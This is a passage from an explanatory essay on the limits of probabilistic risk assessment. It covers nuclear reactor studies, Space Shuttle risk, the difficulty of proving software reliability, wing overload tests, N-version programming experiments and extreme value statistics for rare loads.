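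$$0.05 \times 0.001 + (0.95 \times 0.001)^2 \approx 0.000051,$$

or about 1 in 20,000 instead of one in a million. The plant's total rises to one accident in 1.3 million years. A third identical pump would hardly help if the common cause disabled it too, although a calculation that assumed independence would put the chance of losing all three at one in a billion.

The result now depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent figure. At 1 per cent, the chance of losing both pumps is about 1 in 91,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1 in 9,900. Pairs of pumps rarely fail together, so the analyst has far less data on this figure than on failures of single pumps.

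Real plants are also much larger than this one. Lewis and colleagues estimate that a reactor's logic tree may contain billions of paths, so analysts have to select the ones that seem important. Analysts also have to treat partial failures as yes-or-no events, even though a valve may only leak, and a fire may be small or large and may be put out early or late.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Boeing and Bell Labs developed fault trees around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons, according to Boyer (2018), who works on risk analysis at NASA. NASA tried the method on the Apollo programme but dropped it because people believed the estimated risk was too high. NASA did not resume calculating risk until after the Challenger accident.

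In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an upper limit on the damage from a large reactor accident, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate the probability of one. About fifteen years later the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser at the commission, wondered whether anyone should dare to undertake such a study before they knew how. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the result in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, and describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

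Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100. They estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way, or 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. They found that small leaks, operating disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk, although regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. In one of the two reactors, the largest contributor was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. The industry had dealt with the problem by 1978.

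In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review Rasmussen's study. The group, which included former critics and defenders of the study, judged its method sound and the work honest, but rejected its claim to precision. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had often used the cautious inputs that regulators preferred, and had given no credit for improvisation like that of the operators during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Both choices raised the estimated risk, while weak treatment of common-cause failures lowered it. The reviewers were sure that the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of 5, was too small, but could not say by how much.

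One of their examples concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three adjacent rods would all fail to go in, and they knew that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, the answer is one in a trillion. If all three fail on 1 per cent of the occasions when one does, it is one in a million. The team had no good way of choosing, so they multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root:

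$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average of the same two numbers gives roughly one in a million, a thousand times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the procedure's arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

Operating experience gave a better estimate for the shutdown system as a whole. Engineers testing an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the system inoperable, one such fault in 659 reactor-years. NRC staff assumed monthly tests, so a fault would go undetected for about two weeks. They calculated that the system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate.

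The industry's defenders disagreed with the reviewers more about the size of the risk than about the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* draws on earlier critiques for the power companies' research institute. It concludes that the study's average figure was most likely 12 times too high, and that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

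The NRC then said it did not regard the study's overall number as reliable. About two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. But Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, blame the melt mainly on inadequate control room instruments, which the study's calculation had left out.

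### How often cores have melted

Benjamin and colleagues count three commercial accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is 1 in 5,000, or four times the rate that Rasmussen's team calculated. Other ways of counting give quite different answers:

| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
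| Accidents, whole record to about 2014 | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Melted cores (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Accidents in the early years only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Accidents from risks that analysts had recognised | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

For a comparison with the Reactor Safety Study, the count of melted cores is arguably the right one. A frequency per reactor-year, multiplied by the number of reactor-years, gives the expected number of melted cores, whether or not they melt together. But three cores that melt because of one wave are weaker evidence about the underlying rate than three separate accidents would be. The early-years figure is biased upward, because the period ends shortly after the second accident. (A broader definition of core damage would raise the count, since some fuel also melted at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent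 in France in 1969 and 1980.)

The last row contains only Fukushima because Benjamin and colleagues attribute the other two accidents to causes that analysts had left out. They note that the row's rate is comparable to the study's 1 in 20,000. This suggests that the arithmetic for the listed sequences may have been about right, but people who live near a reactor are also at risk from unlisted accidents.

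If the true rate had been the study's central figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 per cent. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, three accidents would be unsurprising. The study also covered American reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. Reactors have since run for roughly another 5,000 reactor-years, apparently without another meltdown, which lowers the accident rate to about 1 in 7,000. The central figure was therefore probably too low by a single-digit factor, and the record does not support the view that it was 12 times too high.

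Later claims are much bolder. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, report that the French manufacturer Areva estimated one core-damage incident per 1.6 million reactor-years for its new EPR reactor, and that figures above a million are now common. They quote the physicist Suvrat Raju, who calls the results of nuclear safety assessments "untenable in the light of empirical data". This is convincing as a judgement of assessors' claims overall, but accidents in old reactors cannot directly refute a figure for a new design. Experience cannot confirm the figure either, because at that rate 400 reactors of the new design would have one accident every 4,000 years on average.

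### Fukushima: a missing sequence and a shared cause

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded most of the generators, the panels that distribute electricity, the pumps that drew in cooling water and some of the batteries. Three reactors lost cooling and melted over the next few days.

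Suppose a generator fails once in 100 demands. A fault tree that joins two of them with an "and" gate, and treats their failures as independent, gives a 1 in 10,000 probability that both fail. If sea water floods the basement where both stand, that probability is close to 1. Analysts usually look for common causes among identical components, such as the two pumps in the imaginary reactor, but the water at Fukushima disabled several kinds of equipment that had little in common except their location.

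The reactors were not independent of each other either. Downer (2013) notes in *Disowning Fukushima* that builders put several reactors on one site because it is cheaper, and Fukushima Daiichi had six. Fallout from the first explosion made the area around the neighbouring reactors dangerously radioactive and hindered the people trying to save them. A calculation that treats each reactor separately, and assumes a full crew is free to attend to it, leaves out this effect.

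Fukushima is a less obvious failure of completeness, because everyone in Japan knew about tsunamis. Benjamin and colleagues count the accident as a known risk, and say that no one can rule out that it was simply an extremely rare event. The plant's designers had provided for a much lower wave, and estimating such extremes is a separate problem. But nobody had properly worked through the sequence that followed a higher wave, in which several reactors had no electricity for days. Downer reports that the emergency plans did not mention cooling a core with sea water, and that operators borrowed torches from nearby homes to read the gauges. In Vrouwenvelder's terms, this was a hazard that people knew in principle and ignored. A sequence adds nothing to the calculated total whether the analyst has never heard of it or has left it out as too unlikely.

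### The Shuttle in hindsight

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the Space Shuttle's final risk assessment, which included lessons from 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk of losing the vehicle and crew on each important flight, given the design at the time. This let NASA check its old beliefs about risk with a better model.

The estimated risk for the first shuttle flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger. Managers had believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, and even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low by these figures.

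The retrospective figures may be too high. With a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss is $0.9^{24}$, or about 8 per cent. NASA may have been lucky, or the analysts, who by then knew which two faults had each destroyed a Shuttle, may have given those faults too much weight when estimating the risk of the early flights. But the estimate of 1 in 10 would have to be about 10,000 times too high for the managers to have been right.

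Hamlin found that the risk of flying the Shuttle hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after accidents, and although it sometimes rose, it ended almost ten times lower than it began. Benjamin and colleagues, who reproduce her results, say that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. After NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the foam insulation on the external tank, more debris struck the Shuttle and the risk rose by about 80 per cent. In 2003 a piece of this foam punctured Columbia's wing, and the Shuttle broke up on its return.

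To estimate what a good PRA would have predicted in the 1980s, Benjamin and colleagues removed from Hamlin's model what engineers had learned from the two accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the risk in the full model was about five times what such an assessment would have predicted. If the full figure was 1 in 10, careful analysts would have arrived at roughly 1 in 50, which would have been far more useful than 1 in 100,000 but still much too low. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was about three.

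Other rockets show a similar gap. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, state that new launch vehicles have failed significantly more often in their early flights than PRA predicted. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the size of the gap from how failure rates fell as engineers found and fixed each fault. They estimated that the total risk at the start was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which was developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. Delta had hardly any gap. Its designers had started from the existing Thor rocket, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable, so most of the problems an assessment of Delta might have missed had already appeared in Thor. This method infers the unknown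 risks from later improvement instead of comparing flights with an actual PRA, but the results fit the bridge builders' experience that surprises are fewer when a design stays close to an old one.

### What the total leaves out

PRA adds up the probabilities of the sequences on a list, so any missing sequence counts as zero. Cautious values elsewhere may offset the omission, but only by accident. Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle to make the trees complete in a mathematical sense. They thought analysts should instead show, with reasonable assurance, that what they had omitted was small. This standard is sensible but hard to meet for sequences nobody has thought of. One of the reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be confident that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

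Downer and Ramana argue that this sets reactor assessments apart from most engineering claims, even though the same profession produces them. People trust engineers about bridges and aircraft because the products visibly work. With reactors, too few accidents are expected for experience to justify the same trust, and when one happens, governments treat it as a one-off that has little bearing on other plants or on the experts' ability to assess them. Downer calls this "disowning" the accident.

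Each explanation has some truth in it. Chernobyl's design was unusual, the operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes, and the wave at Fukushima was exceptional. Engineers also corrected many of the faults afterwards, so the old rate should overstate the present risk. But every accident has particular causes, so excluding accidents on those grounds would exclude all of them. A consistent analyst who excludes Chernobyl should at least exclude the safe years of all similar reactors too, and should ask whether anyone had predicted trouble with that design before 1986. The claim that engineers have now fixed the problem also deserves some skepticism, because people could have said the same after each earlier accident.

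Downer's more practical complaint is that people prepare less for accidents that have been assigned a very small probability. He describes how regulators in the 1960s and 1970s shifted from studying the consequences of accidents to separating "credible" accidents from "hypothetical" ones, which they could ignore. At the time of Fukushima, the NRC had guidelines for managing severe accidents, but training in them was voluntary, and an audit found that American plants had largely neglected them.

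Defenders of PRA mostly value it for finding and ranking weaknesses, not for the total. The check valve is one example. Another is a device that automatically stops certain pumps if the control rods fail to go in. It cut the calculated chance of a core melt from that cause by a factor of 10 in the reactor that Rasmussen's team studied, but some other reactors still lacked it in 1978. Defenders also revise their assessments. In 1989 the NRC issued a draft study of five plants that updated and extended the Reactor Safety Study. Hamlin describes the Shuttle assessment as a living analysis, and NASA's analysts added inspection and repair in orbit to it once those became part of the programme. When the NRC regulates, it combines the numbers with engineering judgement.

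A ranking is less sensitive to error than a total, because a mistake that doubles every probability leaves the order unchanged. But other mistakes can change the order. In the imaginary reactor, an analyst who assumes the pumps fail independently will find that the valve accounts for 20 of every 21 failures of emergency cooling, and will spend the money on a better valve. If 5 per cent of pump failures have a common cause, the pumps account for about 70 per cent of the cooling failures, and the money should be spent on them instead. The ranking also leaves out any sequence the analyst missed. Revision helps with both problems, though for the Shuttle the most important revisions came after the accidents.

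Doorn and Hansson value PRA mainly for setting priorities and judging safety measures. They think the uncertainties are usually too great for it to give an objective probability of failure or an objective value for the damage. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

Their division of labour is reasonable, although, as at Tacoma Narrows, spare strength does not help against every unforeseen danger. Stronger pipes would not have helped at Fukushima, but a higher sea wall or more varied backups might have. One diesel generator there kept running. It was cooled by air instead of sea water and stood on slightly higher ground. It supplied reactors 5 and 6, which did not melt down, partly because both were already shut down for inspection. Designers can put a different kind of backup in a different place without knowing how likely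 the others are to flood, and they can use PRA to decide which system needs it most.

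## What tests and a clean record can prove

Anyone can work out, for any clean record, the kind of upper limit that Lewis and colleagues drew from the early reactors. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

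$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of no failures in 3,000 trials. For a machine that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials.

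The Shuttle's 24 flights before the Challenger accident put the risk below about 1 in 8 per flight. The engineers' and the managers' estimates were both well below that limit.

### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for an airliner system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that even a system that just meets this requirement has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

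Engineers can get around this for a pump by testing its parts and using their failure rates. Software failures, however, come from mistakes that are there from the start, not from wear. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the possible shortcuts and concluded that none gets close to the target.

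One shortcut is to extrapolate from the record of debugging. As programmers fix bugs, the failure rate falls, and a curve fitted to the successive rates might predict how reliable the program will eventually be. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli assumed that the trend would continue and calculated how long testers would need to find the last bug that had to be fixed before each program reached a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

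Testing improves reliability more slowly as it goes on because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that one command and control system's estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

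Testing can take far less time for systems that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. But flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, and testers also have to check that each answer is right. A more practical solution is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so the plant needed other safeguards. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure.

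Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean test says about the future if the observer has nothing else to go on. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a distribution of belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the evidence. To represent ignorance, they gave every failure rate $\lambda$ the same weight. (A more usual choice breaks down when there are no failures, which is the case that matters here.) After a clean run of length $t_0$, the chance of a further clean period $t$ is

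$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore support only an even chance of another thousand, and engineers would have to observe a billion hours without failure to support an even chance of a billion more.

The prior is unrealistic, as Littlewood and Strigini concede, because nobody really thinks that a flight control program is as likely to fail a thousand times an hour as once a year. They also tried more favourable priors, and asked what an observer would have to believe before the test to expect, after 1,000 clean hours, an even chance of surviving another million. In their most lenient example, the observer already had to believe before the test that the program had a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, so the test added almost nothing.

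### What prior confidence adds

Airliners rely heavily on software, and Strigini (2025) calls scheduled air travel remarkably safe. He recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood asked how Airbus could claim that its computerised flight controls met their one-in-a-billion failure requirement. The certifying authorities did not apply that number to software. They required good development practice and documentation instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far short of the assurance needed.

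Later statistical work explains how good practice and testing might support each other. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for only a small part of a prior, such as being 95 per cent sure that the program has no critical fault. It then fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. If $c$ is the assessor's confidence, and the program, if it is faulty, fails at rate $\lambda$, the chance of a failure in a further period $t$ is at most

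$$\max_{\lambda}\; \frac{(1-c)\left(e^{-\lambda t_0} - e^{-\lambda (t_0 + t)}\right)}{c + (1-c)\,e^{-\lambda t_0}}$$

A very faulty program would almost certainly have failed during the test, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably not fail soon. The worst case lies in between. For $c = 0.95$, the results are much better than the ones from ignorance:

| Further period, compared with the clean test | Chance of failure, starting from ignorance | Highest chance of failure, starting 95 per cent sure of no fault |
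|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as long | 9% | 0.2% |
| Equally long | 50% | 1.3% |
| Ten times as long | 91% | 3.6% |
| Without limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 5% |

This suits the way airlines introduce an aircraft. A few aircraft fly first, and their clean hours support flying a larger fleet for somewhat longer. That fleet's hours then support the next step. But nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours before the aircraft enters service, and the last row depends entirely on the assessor's 5 per cent doubt. If the assessor is confident only that the failure probability is below some small value, the bound approaches that value as clean tests accumulate. Strigini (2023) says this helps "only in the long run".

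One source of the 95 per cent is the record of the company's methods. If its last $n$ products all met their reliability target, and the assessor knew nothing about the methods beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will meet it at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. To reach 95 per cent this way, the company needs 18 successes in a row on similar products, and someone has to know that all 18 met their targets. Reviews and mathematical proofs can also raise the confidence, though they have errors of their own.

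The assessor also has to believe that the tests resemble real operation and that the trials are independent of one another. Later versions of the method let the assessor express doubt about independence, and even modest doubt can greatly lower the reliability that the method guarantees.

Aviation's record gives some support for a high starting confidence. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software did what its specification required. The problems have been in the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a system that automatically pushed the nose down, the designers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. An assessor could have been rightly confident that the program matched its specification and still have been wrong about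 the aircraft's safety. Tests based on the same requirements would probably not have revealed the problem.

Some critics dispute the statistical framing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on certain reliability predictions because nobody could have confidence in the results. In a reply to critics, Littlewood and Strigini agree that statistics cannot establish ultra-high reliability in advance, but deny that the critics have found another kind of evidence that can. Their reply seems right to me in one limited respect: a certifier who approves software because it was developed using good practice is still betting that it will rarely fail, even if nobody estimates the probability.

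### Why one overload test can be enough

A wing has to be about as reliable as the flight controls, but engineers can certify it without running it for 3 billion hours because they can deliberately apply the rare loads that threaten it. If a wing carries 1.5 times its limit load, it will also carry every smaller load of the same kind without failing in that mode, including loads from gusts so rare that a pilot might never meet one. FlightGlobal reports that American rules require the structure to hold its ultimate load for three seconds, and that Boeing's test of the 787 wing took a little over two hours.

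Boeing tested the second 777 off the assembly line by bending its wings up, down and unevenly (Boeing, *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*). The wings broke at 154 per cent of limit load, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*.

The Airbus A380 did slightly worse. Associated Press' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006) reports that in a February 2006 test in Toulouse, a wing ruptured between the engines at 1.45 times limit load, 3.3 per cent short of the target, after engineers had bent its tip up by 24.3 feet. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) adds that the calculations had predicted the breaking point to within 3 per cent, and that earlier efforts to save weight may have left no room for error. Airbus began adding a small strengthening package to wings on the production line, according to Kingsley-Jones. Flight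 International quotes Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of the parent company, as saying the test "will not be redone".

This was a reasonable position. The test had shown directly that the wing could carry 45 per cent more than its limit load, but for the last few per cent Airbus relied on a calculation. The test had just checked that calculation at a very similar load, so the extrapolation was far smaller than predicting a billion hours from a thousand.

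When a structure survives a test load, engineers can infer that it will survive smaller loads, but only if the loads lie on a single scale, so that "smaller" has a clear meaning. A wing that survives bending upwards may still fail when it twists, which is why Boeing tested several kinds of load. The stresses in the structure must also rise steadily with the load, with no sudden change of behaviour at some lower load. A test with a steady sideways push would not have revealed the twisting at Tacoma Narrows.

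Finally, the wings in service have to resemble the tested wing. Suppose the strength of wings follows a normal distribution with a scatter of 5 per cent, and the only evidence of its average is one wing that broke at 1.54 times limit load. The chance that another wing would break at limit load is then about 1 in 3 million. With a scatter of 13 per cent, like that of the steel beams in SP 577, it would be about 1 in 35. The single test is convincing only because manufacturers control their materials and workmanship closely, which they have to show separately.

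The test also leaves out damage that builds up under ordinary loads, so engineers need a separate test for repeated loads, as with the Comet. In 2012, the European regulator, EASA, ordered inspections of the whole A380 fleet for cracks in the feet of the wing ribs, and Airbus put the cost of the modifications at €260 million, according to AIN's *EASA Requires A380 Structural Inspection for Cracking* (2013). An EASA directive (2012) also required repeated inspections of a front spar, one of the wing's main beams.

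### Why software has no overload test

Program inputs do not form a scale of severity. Suppose a program divides by the difference between two sensor readings. It works with readings of 300 and 100, and with 200 and 100, but crashes when both are 100. These readings are not extreme, and a tester who tried only large values would have missed them.

Littlewood and Strigini write that a bridge designer can over-engineer, allowing for uncertainties by designing for an extra load, but a programmer usually has no quantity to increase by 50 per cent. Some things behave a little like a load, such as the amount of work an operating system has to handle at once. Even there, they write, nobody clearly understands how the load affects failures, so stress testing is more useful for finding bugs than for measuring reliability.

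A small change to a program is also less reassuring than a small change to a structure. Slightly thickening a wing's skin will usually have a slight effect on the wing's strength, but replacing one character in a program can make it fail on every input, or on one in a million. A repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so testers need a new clean run after each repair before they can be confident that it did no harm.

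### Multiplying small probabilities

If nobody can show that a single program fails only once in a billion hours, perhaps three less reliable programs can be combined into a system that is reliable enough. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. Butler and Finelli explain the appeal with a calculation. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours, and testers can measure each version's failure rate of one in a million.

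If their failures are not independent, the same three versions could fail together anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours. This is the same common-cause problem as with the reactor pumps, except that the shared cause is a misunderstanding among programmers rather than a cable.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, different for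 each student. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, including two on which eight failed, when fewer than one such case would have been expected.

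Some of the mistakes were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Programs shared failures across the two universities as well as within each one, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

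Versions can fail together even if the programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. If $\theta$ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, the chance that two versions both fail on a random input is the average of $\theta^2$:

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Assuming independence gives only the first term. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million, but in this example they fail together on 1 in 10,000.

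Diversity still helped in the experiment. One can calculate from Knight and Leveson's counts that a vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37 cases in a million, against about 700 for an average single version. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently. Six of the versions never failed, so any one of them alone would have done better than the average vote. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also find clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

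Knight and Leveson were careful about how far they extended their result. The programs were short, from 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused these critics of inaccuracies. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments also found more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

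A better result in a future experiment would not justify multiplying the versions' failure rates, because researchers can observe shared failures only if those failures are fairly common. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Testers who ran them for 100 years would most likely see no shared failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would claim a system failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours, more than 300 times too low. To rule out the shared failures directly, they would have to test for as long as they would test a single program with the same target failure rate.

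Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost roughly three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that large language models have made programs cheap to write. Cheap versions make it easier to measure how often programs fail together at ordinary failure rates, but they don't make the programs more likely to fail independently. Versions from the same AI model may well reflect more shared misconceptions than the 27 students' versions did.

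## Estimating events beyond the data

A wing test to 1.5 times the limit load is only as reliable as the estimate of that load. For natural loads such as wind, snow and floods, designers often need to know the load expected once in a hundred or a thousand years, but they may have only fifty years of measurements. The designers of Fukushima's sea wall had this problem with tsunamis. Designers fit a probability distribution to the measurements and estimate the rare values from its tail, where they have little or no data.

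In 1994 Ove Ditlevsen, a Danish structural engineer, called the main difficulty *distribution arbitrariness*. Hansson explains that engineers often have too few tests to tell whether a material's strength follows, say, a gamma or a lognormal distribution. The choice hardly matters near the middle of the distribution, but the curves can differ greatly in the tails.

Suppose a load averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A normal and a lognormal distribution with those values give these chances of exceeding various levels:

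| Level | Normal | Lognormal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16% | 15% | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 150 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 930 | 34 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 6,300 | about 550 |

Thirty measurements would usually fit the normal and lognormal distributions about equally well. On average, 0.7 of the thirty would exceed 1.4 under the normal distribution and 1.1 under the lognormal, a difference too small to choose between them. But the chance of exceeding 2 is about 1 in 3 million under the normal distribution, 1 in 6,000 under the lognormal, and 1 in 29,000 under a gamma distribution. A designer with a target of 1 in 100,000 would accept the structure under the normal distribution and reject it under the other two.

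Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979) pointed out in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making* that the problem is worst when a design has to be very reliable and information is scarce. They blamed it on trying to choose a distribution from physical and statistical evidence alone. In practice, structural engineers have dealt with the problem by adopting a convention. In *Reliability*, the JCSS tells engineers to calculate with standardised types of distribution, and to use another type only in special situations and after testing it on representative data.

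A convention is enough for comparing designs and for calibrating new codes to old ones. Ditlevsen, in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, considers such calibration the only practicable and politically reasonable way to set targets at present. But engineers cannot use a convention to determine how often the snow on a roof will exceed twice its average. Hansson thinks this ignorance about tails is a major reason engineers often use safety factors even for dangers they would, in theory, prefer to treat with probabilities.

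### What extreme value theory adds

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists adopted early, makes estimates of events beyond the data less arbitrary. The analyst uses only the largest measurements.

One way is to divide the record into blocks, usually years, and keep the maximum of each. A theorem much like the one behind the bell curve covers these block maxima. If the maxima of longer and longer blocks settle down to any distribution at all, after rescaling, it has to belong to a single family, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

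$$P(\text{maximum} \le x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here $\mu$ sets the position of the curve and $\sigma$ sets its scale, but they are not the mean and standard deviation. The shape parameter, $\xi$, determines how quickly the tail falls off.

Keeping only one value a year wastes data when a year has several large floods, so the other way is to keep every value above a high threshold, $u$. For most familiar distributions, the amount $y$ by which a value exceeds a high enough threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution, with the same $\xi$:

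$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

If $\xi$ is zero, this becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and each equal increase in $y$ reduces the probability by the same factor. A negative $\xi$ means the load has an upper limit of $u + \sigma/|\xi|$. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail, in which very large values are far more likely than under the exponential curve.

Engineers usually express the result as a return period. The 100-year flood is the flow that the river exceeds once in 100 years on average, or with a probability of about 1 in 100 in any year. If a house stands beside the river for 50 years, the chance of at least one larger flood in that time is therefore about 40 per cent ($1 - 0.99^{50}$).

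To find the level for a return period of $T$ years, suppose the load passes the threshold $\lambda$ times a year on average. It passes $u + y$ on average $\lambda(1+\xi y/\sigma)^{-1/\xi}$ times a year. Setting this equal to $1/T$ and solving for $y$ gives

$$y_T = \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(\lambda T)^{\xi} - 1\right], \qquad \text{or} \quad \sigma \ln(\lambda T) \ \text{ if } \xi = 0$$

With five exceedances a year and a scale of 1, the levels above the threshold are:

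| Return period | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 100 years | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
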